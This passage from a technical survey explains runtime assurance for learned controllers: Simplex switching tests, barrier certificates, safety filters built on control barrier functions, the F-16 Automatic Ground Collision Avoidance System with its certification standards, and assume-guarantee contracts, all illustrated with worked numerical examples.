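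d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

At 20 m/s with the maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², the right-hand side is 2 + 0.015 + 25.76, or about 27.8 m. If the gap is at least that large, the decision module can accept any command for one more period. If the gap is smaller, it can still accept some commands by using the proposed acceleration in the formula instead of the maximum. For example, holding a constant speed requires 27 m, and gentle braking at 2 m/s² requires about 26.5 m.

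The required gap depends heavily on the control period. If the decision module acted only once per second, the gap would have to be about 54.6 m before the module could accept any command.

The test looks only one period ahead, but an induction like the one for classical shields extends its guarantee to all future time. Suppose that d ≥ v²/(2b) at the start of a period, so the vehicle can still stop. If the decision module accepts the proposed command, the test ensures that the inequality also holds at the end of the period. If it rejects the command, the baseline controller brakes. Substituting a = −b reduces the right-hand side of the test to v²/(2b), so braking always passes. The inequality therefore holds at the start of the next period and, by the same argument, at the start of every later one. The vehicle also cannot hit the obstacle mid-period, because the gap only shrinks while the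 vehicle moves forwards and is still not negative at the end.

In the general version described by Hobbs and colleagues, designers need a set of allowed states that the system never leaves under the baseline controller. The decision module predicts the state one period ahead and accepts the command only if that state is in the set.

The induction does not depend on how the advanced controller works, but it does require that the vehicle start in a state from which it can stop, that the measured gap and speed be correct, and that the decision module finish on time. At 20 m/s, each missed decision uses up another 2 m.

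Finally, the baseline controller must be ready at the moment of switching. If the brakes take 0.3 s to respond, the vehicle needs about 6 m more than the formula gives. Aircraft have a similar delay. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a collision-avoidance system may assume an immediate turn of 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, but an F-16 has to roll before its heading changes.

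### Computing the test for harder systems

Few systems have a stopping distance that can be written as one formula. Engineers can find a suitable set of states in several ways, which differ in how much computation they need and how early the system switches to the trusted controller.

The oldest way to build the switching test uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state an energy-like number that decreases under the baseline controller. The states below a chosen level form a region that the system never leaves while the baseline controller is running. If that region contains no unsafe states, the decision module can use it to decide when to switch controllers.

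Hobbs and colleagues apply this to a mass on a damped spring, whose position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. Their Lyapunov function is

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²,

and the region V ≤ 1 is an ellipse inside the allowed square. Checking whether a state lies in it takes a few multiplications. But the ellipse covers only about 69% of the square, while the system would in fact stay within its limits from about 94% of it. A decision module that relies on the ellipse would therefore switch unnecessarily in roughly a quarter of the square. Finding such a function also becomes difficult for systems with many variables. Software can do it automatically when polynomials describe the motion, at a moderate to high computational cost.

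Barrier certificates can fit the safe states more closely. A barrier certificate is a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and satisfies a condition on its rate of change. This condition ensures that h stays positive under the baseline controller once it is positive. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching test from h automatically. They predict its value one period ahead with a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the current value and its rates of change. If ĥ is the prediction for state x and proposed command u, and λ is the largest possible error, the decision module switches when

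ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0.

It also switches if the state could cross one of the system's operating limits within the period, because the error bound applies only inside those limits.

Damare and colleagues tested this on a simulated microgrid, a local electricity network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The advanced controller, a neural network, had to keep the solar panels' output voltage within 3% of 480 volts. The baseline was a conventional voltage controller. In one configuration, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 milliseconds for the baseline.

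To find out how early the test switches, they replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the decision module switched at an average of 492.1 volts, 0.46% below the limit of 494.4. This was about three control periods, or 9 milliseconds, before a violation would have occurred. Part of that margin is probably unavoidable, because the baseline controller needs room to stop the rise. The decision module could evaluate the barrier certificates, which were polynomials with 41 to 92 terms, in every control period of 3.2 milliseconds.

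Finding h beforehand is the harder work. Damare and colleagues used an optimisation method that is limited to polynomial dynamics. They also implemented an alternative that trains a small neural network to serve as h. A solver checks whether the network satisfies the conditions, and any counterexample it finds guides further training, so the decision module does not have to rely on an unverified network. With either method, the proof applies to a set of equations, and the voltages they gave in comparison runs differed from the detailed simulator's by up to 0.21%.

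Real-time reachability does most of the computation while the system is running. The decision module calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach over a short horizon, given bounds on measurement errors and disturbances. Musau and colleagues did this on a one-tenth-scale self-driving racing car. The car chose a new command every 50 milliseconds, and its computer had up to 25 milliseconds to calculate where the car might be during the next second if it held that command. The algorithm covers the possible positions with boxes. It starts with coarse time steps, then keeps halving them and recalculating while time remains. If any box touches a wall, a cone or the predicted position of another car, the safety controller takes over.

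Because the boxes always cover too much, the test can raise false alarms. Musau and colleagues ran three controllers without switching and counted how many of their commands the test labelled safe. A controller that steers towards the largest gap had the fewest collisions, but a relatively low share of its commands were labelled safe because it often drives close to walls and other cars. The number of alarms was therefore a poor guide to the danger.

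The induction does not cover this set-up. The safety controller also used gap following, and nobody had verified it. The test predicts what happens if the car keeps following the proposed command, but not whether the safety controller could then recover. Musau and colleagues chose a one-second horizon after measuring how long the small car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. At 20 m/s, the same test would let the full-size vehicle hold its speed with a gap of 24 m, which is too short for it to stop. Musau and colleagues also assumed that other cars would keep their speed and direction during that second. Their ordinary Linux computer could occasionally miss a deadline.

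### Checking a plan instead of a controller

Another option is to simulate the baseline controller from the predicted next state until the system reaches a condition known to be safe, such as a standstill. For the spring, this would recover most of the states that the ellipse leaves out. But it takes more computation during operation, and its predictions become less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

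Mehmood and colleagues build on this idea to remove the need for a verified baseline controller. In their Black-Box Simplex Architecture, the decision module checks a complete plan, which is a sequence of commands, and always keeps the last plan that passed. Each control period has the following steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller adds further commands to it that are meant to bring the system to safety.
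3. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan keeps the system safe forever, including when the last command repeats indefinitely, it replaces the stored plan.
4. The decision module carries out the next command of whichever plan is now stored.

Suppose the vehicle travels at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, and the advanced controller proposes an acceleration of 3 m/s². The baseline controller completes the plan with full braking to a standstill. This plan needs 27.8 m, so the decision module stores it and the vehicle accelerates. One period later, the speed is 20.3 m/s, the gap is about 28 m, and the advanced controller proposes the same acceleration. The new plan would need about 28.6 m, so the decision module rejects it and carries out the rest of the stored plan, which is to brake.

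The stored plan is always safe from the current state, because a new plan can replace it only after passing the check, and the rest of a safe plan is also safe. This proves that the system is safe whatever the two controllers produce, even if the baseline controller is wrong or crashes without producing a plan. If the check takes too long, the decision module abandons it and uses the stored plan. Designers still have to trust the decision module, the model and the measured state, and they must supply a safe initial plan.

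A bad baseline controller reduces performance but not safety, because the decision module has to reject harmless commands when the baseline controller fails to find a safe plan. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the advanced controller stays in full control if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the baseline controller finds such a plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

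They first tested the architecture on simulated robots that start on a circle and have to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers used model-predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a sequence of commands over a short horizon. They made the controllers unreliable by cutting the optimisation short. The decision module required robots to stay at least 1.7 units apart throughout the plan. At the end of the plan, the robots also had to be moving in straight lines that never cross, so that they could continue forever without colliding.

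With seven robots, the baseline controller produced an unsafe plan at the eleventh step, and the stored plan brought all the robots to safety. With twelve robots, the decision module rejected ten plans, but every robot reached its target. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724 units.

If the model includes uncertainty, the decision module has to calculate all the states the plan could lead to, rather than run a single simulation. For the seven robots, this took a laptop about 1.5 milliseconds with uncertain measurements and 2 milliseconds with random disturbances, compared with a control period of 300 milliseconds. A stored plan doesn't react to deviations, so the range of possible positions grows as the plan goes on, which makes long plans harder to accept when uncertainty is high.

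The second study used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller consisted of neural networks that give turning advice to avoid collisions, from the same prototype system for unmanned aircraft whose networks Katz and colleagues had verified individually. Proofs about what a single network outputs do not establish that the aircraft avoid each other. The system was also designed for encounters between two aircraft, so Mehmood and colleagues adapted it by having each aircraft follow the advice about its nearest neighbour. They compared these networks on their own with Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet (457 metres) apart:

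| Aircraft | Smallest separation with the networks alone | Smallest separation with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet, so the networks also failed with three aircraft. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but sent them on unnecessarily large detours, while Black-Box Simplex kept them closer to their direct routes. With 15 aircraft, the accepted plans produced a roundabout-like manoeuvre that nobody had programmed.

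These results come from a deterministic model that the decision module could simulate exactly. Speed may also be a problem for larger groups. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so it would run less than four times faster than real time for 15 aircraft on a single processor. In the two seconds between decisions, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight. The aircraft started almost a minute's flight from the centre, so longer plans would need faster code or several processors.

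### Giving control back

In the original Simplex architecture, the advanced controller stays off after a mistake until a person turns it back on. The system remains safe but may never finish its task. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for returning control to a neural network and a procedure for retraining it while the trusted controller is in charge.

The rule for returning control to the network can be fairly simple because the safety proof does not depend on it. The decision module still tests every command after the network regains control, so a premature return only leads to another switch to the trusted controller. Phan and colleagues suggest that the decision module either simulate the network for several steps and return control if no switch would occur in that time, or wait until the system is well away from the switching boundary.

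They used the second rule for a simulated rover that drives to a target between obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. Its baseline controller brakes, turns to a randomly chosen safe direction and drives on slowly enough to remain recoverable. At full speed, the baseline takes over if the next command would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m of the rover. This threshold includes 0.2 m for braking, a safety margin of 0.2 m and 0.01 m for obstacles that protrude between two sensor beams. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which rules out another switch for the next few steps.

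While the baseline controller drives, the network runs in shadow mode. It still proposes commands, but the system doesn't execute them. Software instead simulates one step for each proposal. For the rover, a command that would have triggered a switch receives a reward of −20,000, reaching the target earns 10,000, and any other command loses points in proportion to the remaining distance. The network then learns from these examples together with those from its original training.

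The rover started 10,000 runs from random positions. The baseline controller took over in 456 of them and drove for 70,974 steps in total, each of which produced one update to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested different versions of the network without the baseline controller, from the same 1,000 starting positions:

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
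|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Proposed a command that would trigger a switch | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations where the network had made mistakes, helped more than 3 million further steps of the original training. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the table does not show how well the improvement carries over to new surroundings.

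The second case was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes and should keep their blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. An excessive dose is dangerous because the device cannot take insulin back. The baseline controller can only switch off the pump, so the decision module must hand over control before a fall below 4 mmol/L becomes unavoidable. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. In simulation, it triggered a switch in 250 of the first 400 runs, and retraining then prevented any switches in the remaining 9,600. In separate tests, the original network eventually proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 runs, while the retrained one never did.

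The guarantee for the pancreas covers only low glucose. With the pump off, glucose can rise above 11, and the baseline controller can do nothing to lower it. Returning control to the network is therefore necessary for the patient's health as well as for performance.

Phan and colleagues also examined which actions a network should learn from, on which Hamilton and colleagues disagreed with Könighofer and colleagues. On a pendulum task, Phan and colleagues trained some networks on the baseline controller's replacement actions and others on their own unrecoverable actions, with a penalty. In tests without the baseline controller, networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks trained with penalties never proposed one in runs of 500 steps.

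Hamilton and colleagues saw a similar failure with PPO, which normally learns only from its own actions. But one of the two algorithms Phan and colleagues tried can learn from any controller's actions, and it failed in the same way. The failures are therefore more likely due to a lack of bad examples than to learning from another controller's actions. The microgrid study supports this, since Damare and colleagues got comparable improvements from the baseline controller's actions and from shadow mode. In both cases, they added the network's original mistake to the training data with a large penalty.

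### Switching too early, too often, or with nowhere to stop

A decision module that switches too early is safe but causes unnecessary interruptions, which matter more in some applications than in others. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than a false alarm, because people can usually take the stairs. Where an interruption could ruin a mission, designers can tolerate far fewer false alarms. A more accurate safe set, a shorter control period or tighter bounds on uncertainty can reduce false alarms, but all of these require more work or better hardware.

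Repeated switching can occur even with an exact test. Suppose the vehicle travels at 20 m/s with a gap of 27.7 m, and the advanced controller always proposes an acceleration of 3 m/s². The gap is slightly too small, so the vehicle brakes. One period later, it has slowed to 19.2 m/s with a gap of 25.74 m. The test now requires only 25.70 m, so the vehicle accelerates, and in the next period it brakes again. Nothing unsafe has happened, but the passengers have gone from full braking to full acceleration and back within 0.3 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this switching can also wear out machinery and interrupt other components.

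The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away, as on the rover. The racing car's advanced controller had to propose safe commands for 30 consecutive periods, or 1.5 seconds, before it regained control. On the microgrid, h had to be large enough to stay positive for several periods at its current rate of change. These rules leave the less capable baseline controller in charge longer than safety requires. Designers can also blend the two controllers' commands near the boundary, or use a safety filter, which changes a command only as much as necessary.

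A car can pull over and a drone can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. Its baseline controller can enter a loiter circle, a closed path it can repeat without hitting anything. For the F-16s, the initial safe plan was for every aircraft to fly clockwise circles. Similarly, a spacecraft can coast around a nearby one on an elliptical path. Hobbs and colleagues note that even a tiny disturbance can push a system off such a path, so the baseline controller should steer it back, or designers should prove that a wider region around the path is safe.

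The proof that a loiter circle is safe covers only what the model includes. The F-16 model does not include fuel, so circling forever counts as safe, although a real aircraft would eventually have to land. Mehmood and colleagues describe the circles as a way to give people time to intervene.

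## Safety filters that adjust commands, and runtime assurance in aircraft

A Simplex design always carries out either the advanced controller's command or the baseline controller's. A safety filter can also choose a command in between. At each step, it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − p‖² subject to a(x) · u + b(x) ≥ 0.

Here p is the proposed command, x is the current state, and u can be any command within the limits of the actuators, such as motors, brakes or control surfaces. The inequality describes which commands are safe in state x. If p satisfies it, p is already the nearest safe command, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

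Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, and standard software finds a solution whenever one exists. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) used such programs to combine performance goals with safety constraints derived from control barrier functions, with cars as the intended application.

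### The barrier condition

Much like the barrier certificates in some Simplex designs, a control barrier function h is negative outside the safe set and zero or positive inside it. The filter could simply forbid h from falling when it reaches 0, but a computer that picks a command ten times a second would usually step over that exact point. The condition therefore applies throughout the safe set and becomes looser further from the edge:

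dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. This allows h to shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. If h starts at h₀, then after t seconds it is still at least h₀e^(−αt), which is never negative, so the system stays in the safe set.

Suppose an object moves towards a wall at distance d, and the controller sets its speed v directly. With h = d, the rate of change of h is −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αd. If α is 1 per second and the object is 2 m from the wall, the filter reduces a request for 5 m/s to 2 m/s. The limit falls as d shrinks, so the object is 0.74 m away after one second and 0.10 m away after three, and it never touches the wall.

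With α = 4 per second, the limit at 2 m would be 8 m/s, so the request for 5 m/s would pass unchanged until the object was 1.25 m away. A larger α delays the intervention but makes it more abrupt. If the controller holds each command for 0.1 s, α must not exceed 10 per second, because the object could otherwise cover the whole remaining distance before the next decision.

This simple model is good enough for some real machines. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where anyone can submit code over the internet to drive small robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. The operators do not check the code. A filter based on control barrier functions adjusts the robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions.

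### When no command satisfies the constraint

A car cannot change its speed instantly. The vehicle from the earlier examples can brake at no more than 8 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. With α = 1 per second, the rule v ≤ αd allows it to travel at 20 m/s when the obstacle is only 20 m away. At that point, the speed limit is falling by 20 m/s every second, but the brakes can reduce the speed by only 8 m/s. No available command keeps the vehicle within the limit, so the quadratic program has no solution.

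A smaller α avoids this. With α = 0.4 per second, the limit at 20 m/s falls exactly as fast as the brakes can slow the vehicle. But the vehicle can then travel at 20 m/s only when it is at least 50 m from the obstacle, twice its stopping distance.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two things a designer has to prove. Commands that satisfy the constraint must keep the system in the safe set, and every state in that set must have at least one such command within the actuators' limits. The second is easy to overlook when several constraints apply at once, because each may be satisfied by some command while no single command satisfies them all. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for whether such a command exists when both the system's motion and the safety constraints are linear. The tests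 identify a region where the filter always has a solution and detect conflicts that no choice of constants like α can remove. Since most machines are not linear, designers usually add a backup controller for moments when the filter finds no solution.

For the vehicle, a better barrier function includes the stopping distance: h = d − v²/16. The condition then limits the acceleration to

a ≤ −8 + 8αh/v.

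At the edge of the safe set, h is 0 and the filter requires full braking, which the vehicle can always deliver. The table compares the highest acceleration the filter allows at 20 m/s, in m/s², with the rule of the Simplex design for a control period of 0.1 s. "Any" means that even the maximum of +3 m/s² is allowed.

| Gap | Filter, α = 1 per second | Filter, α = 2 per second | Simplex design |
|---|---|---|---|
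| 50 m | +2 | any | any |
| 40 m | −2 | any | any |
| 30 m | −6 | −4 | any |
| 27 m | −7.2 | −6.4 | 0, otherwise full braking |
| 25 m | −8 | −8 | full braking |

The filter brakes earlier and more gradually, which avoids abrupt switching but gives up some performance that the Simplex design keeps. Hobbs and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated both designs on a vehicle approaching a wall.

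### Safe sets that respect the actuators

The formula for a single vehicle's stopping distance is easy to derive, but most systems have no such formula. Reachability analysis computes the safe set numerically, working backwards from the bad states as the calculation for a classical shield does. For continuous motion, this means solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, usually on a grid of states. The result is the largest safe set the actuators allow, up to the accuracy of the grid. However, the grid has to cover every combination of the state variables, so its size grows exponentially with the number of variables.

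A predictive filter plans ahead at each step instead of storing the set. It searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the proposed command, respects the actuator limits and brings the system to a small region known to be safe, such as a standstill. It then applies only the first command. If it finds no new plan at the next step, it can continue with the previous one, as Black-Box Simplex does.

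A filter that changes each command as little as possible can end up intervening harshly a moment later. In the earlier example, a vehicle was travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 27.7 m when its controller commanded an acceleration of 3 m/s², and the Simplex design braked fully. A predictive filter would reduce the acceleration only to about 2.7 m/s². One period later, the vehicle would have exactly its stopping distance left, and the filter would also have to brake fully.

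Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, address this weakness in filters that rely on a precomputed safe set. Such filters typically intervene only at the set's boundary. For a convex set, they construct a barrier function from how far a state lies between the centre and the boundary. A single parameter then determines how early the filter intervenes. They prove that the filter maintains safety under bounded disturbances. They also offer a learned approximation for computers too slow for the exact version, but the proof does not cover the approximation.

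The methods scale very differently with the number of state variables. The quadratic program itself stays small, because its unknowns are the commands and not the states. The work lies in finding or checking the safe set:

| Method | What the computer has to handle | 2 variables | 6 variables | 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability on a grid | grid points, at 100 per variable | 10⁴ | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
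| Polynomial barrier function of degree 4 | coefficients | 15 | 210 | 1,820 |
| Simulating a fixed backup manoeuvre | equations, including sensitivities | 6 | 42 | 156 |
| Bounding an uncertain manoeuvre with a box | corners of the box | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |
| Predictive planning over 20 steps | predicted state values | 40 | 120 | 240 |

The rows use different units, so only the growth along each row is meaningful. The third and fourth rows follow from methods that Hobbs and colleagues describe. In the third, the filter simulates the backup manoeuvre and calculates how its outcome depends on each variable of the current state, which adds n² equations to the original n. These methods need less computation than a grid, but they usually give smaller safe sets or depend on having a good backup manoeuvre. Predictive planning also gets harder when the motion is non-linear or the plan has to choose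 which side of an obstacle to pass, because a solver may then miss a solution or take too long.

### Deadlock

A filter can keep a system safe and still stop it from ever finishing its task. Suppose a robot has to reach a point directly behind a round pillar, and its controller always proposes driving straight towards that point. The filter slows the robot as it approaches the pillar, until it stops in front of it. Any movement forwards would now violate the constraint, and standing still is the safe command closest to the proposed one, so the filter outputs that command at every later step and the robot stays where it is.

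A slight sideways push would free a robot stuck in front of a round pillar, because the filter restricts only movement towards the pillar, and the sideways part of each new proposal would carry the robot further round. At a long wall, the same push would not free it, because each new proposal would lead it back to the spot opposite its goal.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) characterises such undesired resting points and two related failures, in which the system either moves away without limit or repeats the same loop forever.

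Ames and colleagues add a control Lyapunov function to the quadratic program to represent progress. The function measures how far the system is from its goal and should keep decreasing. The robot at the pillar still gets stuck, because no command there both brings it closer to the goal and satisfies the barrier condition. It needs a planner that lets it move sideways or backwards for a while to get around the pillar.

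### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The best-documented wrapper in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects aircraft with a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The unconscious pilot could not respond to a recorded warning to pull up or to three radio calls from an instructor in another aircraft. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* argues that any further large reduction in accidents requires systems that take control rather than only warn the pilot.

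Auto GCAS is a Simplex design, with the pilot as the advanced controller. The baseline controller has a single manoeuvre, in which it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if this manoeuvre began immediately, and compares it with a terrain map that includes a safety buffer. If the predicted path meets the buffered terrain, the computer starts the manoeuvre. The manoeuvre ends and the pilot regains control as soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the ground.

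A computer could calculate a better escape for each situation, but engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre thoroughly in advance. Pilots also trust this fixed manoeuvre because it matches their training.

Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt it.
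2. **Do not interfere.** It must not activate during landing. The pilot can switch it off, or choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must recover the aircraft when the predicted path meets the buffered terrain.

Preventing collisions comes last because a recovery at the wrong moment can itself cause a crash. For example, an aircraft with a faulty navigation system might roll upside down and pull into the ground. Unnecessary recoveries are also indirectly dangerous. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off, leaving them with no protection.

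Engineers defined "unnecessary" using the time available, which is how long the system could still wait before the recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would have acted sooner. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 metres in that time.

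### Flight tests and lives saved

A major phase of flight testing for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System ended in 2010 with the 103rd flight, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. The system entered service on F-16s in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019.

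The crashes Auto GCAS is designed to prevent were common. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counted 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground while under the pilot's control, killing 24 people. Auto GCAS had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. That is about 1.7 aircraft a year, compared with about 2.6 accidents a year in the earlier period, so the number of saves is plausible.

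The laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a higher official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that Tal Galor, the chief executive of Lockheed Martin Israel, gave the manufacturer's still higher count of at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. In two cases, the pilots woke up during the recovery and helped to pull up. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that the pilots' actions alone would have come too late (*AGCAS technology saves pilots lives*).

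Neither the laboratory nor the manufacturer says, alongside its count of saves, how many aircraft hit the ground despite having the system, so we cannot calculate the success rate in service from these figures. The laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes, but this is a claim about its capability, not a rate calculated from saves and losses.

The US Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

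### From pilots to learned controllers

The recovery logic uses the aircraft's state, a model of its motion and a map, regardless of who or what is flying, so it could protect a learned controller in the same aircraft over the same terrain. The ordered requirements and the checks for failed subsystems would also apply.

The service record is harder to transfer to learned controllers. Pilots are trained to stay away from the ground and seldom need the system, whereas a learned controller might fly close to the limit on every mission, especially if it learned to depend on the wrapper during training. A dozen saves provide little evidence about such frequent use. The 1,600 test recoveries are more relevant, but test crews chose the conditions. The 1.5-second criterion would also need to be replaced, since it is based on the reactions of human pilots.

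A pilot is also a second safeguard and can interrupt a mistaken recovery or switch off a faulty system. The first flights of AI software in fighters have kept this safeguard. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes a US Air Force project, Have Remy, in which software flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, through manoeuvres to evade simulated missiles while human pilots stood by to take over.

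Terrain is also unusually easy to avoid. It does not move, surveyors have mapped it, and satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position, so no learned component has to recognise the ground. Other aircraft are harder to avoid. Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, and Auto GCAS does not prevent them. The Air Force Research Laboratory demonstrated a combined system for both hazards in 2017, but it relied on aircraft sharing their positions by radio, and the data link used in the tests was unsuitable for service. A drone that has to avoid birds or people cannot rely on them to share their positions.

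### ASTM F3269 and certification

In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, its first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the standard follows the Simplex architecture, with a recovery function as the baseline controller, so the complex function does not have to meet the usual certification standards. Simple switching logic and preplanned recoveries make the remaining parts easier to verify. The second edition, from 2021, covers aircraft systems in general and allows other designs, such as safety filters.

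The standard also allows several recovery functions, for example one for the ground, one for other aircraft and one for no-fly zones. Separate functions are easier to verify, but two may be needed at once. One existing design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft might avoid a hill by flying into a no-fly zone. A single recovery function that considers all the dangers together can find a better response, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

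Certification, in which an authority decides whether an aircraft meets its criteria, is separate from compliance with a standard. For commercial aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues cite 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, under which designers have to show that safety constraints hold despite any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", or about once in a billion flight hours. In 2022, Hobbs and colleagues called runtime assurance a "near-term certification path", meaning a prospective route to approval, for controllers that engineers cannot verify by conventional means.

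If a wrapper prevented 98% of crashes, as the laboratory claims Auto GCAS does, the learned controller could cause a dangerous situation no more than about once in 20 million flight hours and still meet the criterion. Testing alone could hardly establish a rate that low. A wrapper with a proof could prevent more than 98% of crashes, but its sensors, computers and model would all have to be reliable enough to support that claim.

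The wrapper also adds parts that can fail, gives attackers another target and increases the evidence needed for certification. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against using a wrapper when a simple controller would meet the requirements or when engineers can exhaustively verify the main controller.

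## Assume-guarantee contracts: how component guarantees combine

A proof about a wrapper depends on the sensors, brakes and computers around it, which different teams or suppliers usually build. An assume-guarantee contract records what each part requires of the others and what it guarantees in return. Engineers can then work out what the assembled machine guarantees without analysing it as a single piece. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard theory, which uses only sets and a few operations on them.

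### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A behaviour is a record of the value of every variable at every moment of one run. The theory treats a component M as the set of behaviours that are possible with that component in place. Connecting two components leaves only the behaviours that are in both sets, so the combined system is M₁ ∩ M₂.

A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours. A contains the behaviours in which the assumption holds, and G contains those in which the guarantee holds. A component M satisfies the contract when

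M ∩ A ⊆ G,

which means that every behaviour of M that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee.

Suppose a vehicle measures its distance to an obstacle once, from d metres away, with an error of e metres. The contract for its distance estimator assumes d ≤ 60 and guarantees e ≤ 0.05d. An error of 2 m is acceptable at 50 m, where the limit is 2.5 m, but not at 30 m, where the limit is 1.5 m. At 70 m, any error is acceptable because the assumption doesn't hold.

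Behaviours outside A make no difference, so we can add all of them to G without changing which components satisfy the contract. This gives the saturated form, (A, G ∪ ¬A), where ¬A is the set of all behaviours outside A. The estimator's saturated guarantee is "e ≤ 0.05d or d > 60". When a contract is saturated, M satisfies it exactly when M ⊆ G.

Saturation makes contracts easy to compare. A saturated contract (A′, G′) refines another saturated contract (A, G) when

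A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

A contract that refines another has a weaker assumption, so it applies in more situations, and a stronger guarantee. Any component that satisfies it also satisfies the original. For example, suppose a car maker requires an error of at most 3 m up to a distance of 60 m, and a supplier guarantees an error of at most 5% of the distance up to 80 m. The supplier's contract refines the car maker's, because 5% of any distance up to 60 m is at most 3 m. The supplier's error can reach 4 m at 80 m, but the car maker's contract allows any error beyond 60 m. A contract that guaranteed an error of at most 1 m only up to 40 m would not refine the car maker's, because it would allow any error between 40 m and 60 m.

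### Combining two contracts

The vehicle also has a braking controller that uses the estimate to stop at a planned point. The distance between the planned and actual stopping points is s metres. The controller's contract assumes e ≤ 2 and guarantees s ≤ e + 1.

For saturated contracts, the composition of (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) has

G = G₁ ∩ G₂,

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The combined guarantee is that both guarantees hold. The combined assumption contains every behaviour in which both assumptions hold, plus those in which a component violates its contract. The system cannot produce these extra behaviours if its components satisfy their contracts, so the assumption need not exclude them.

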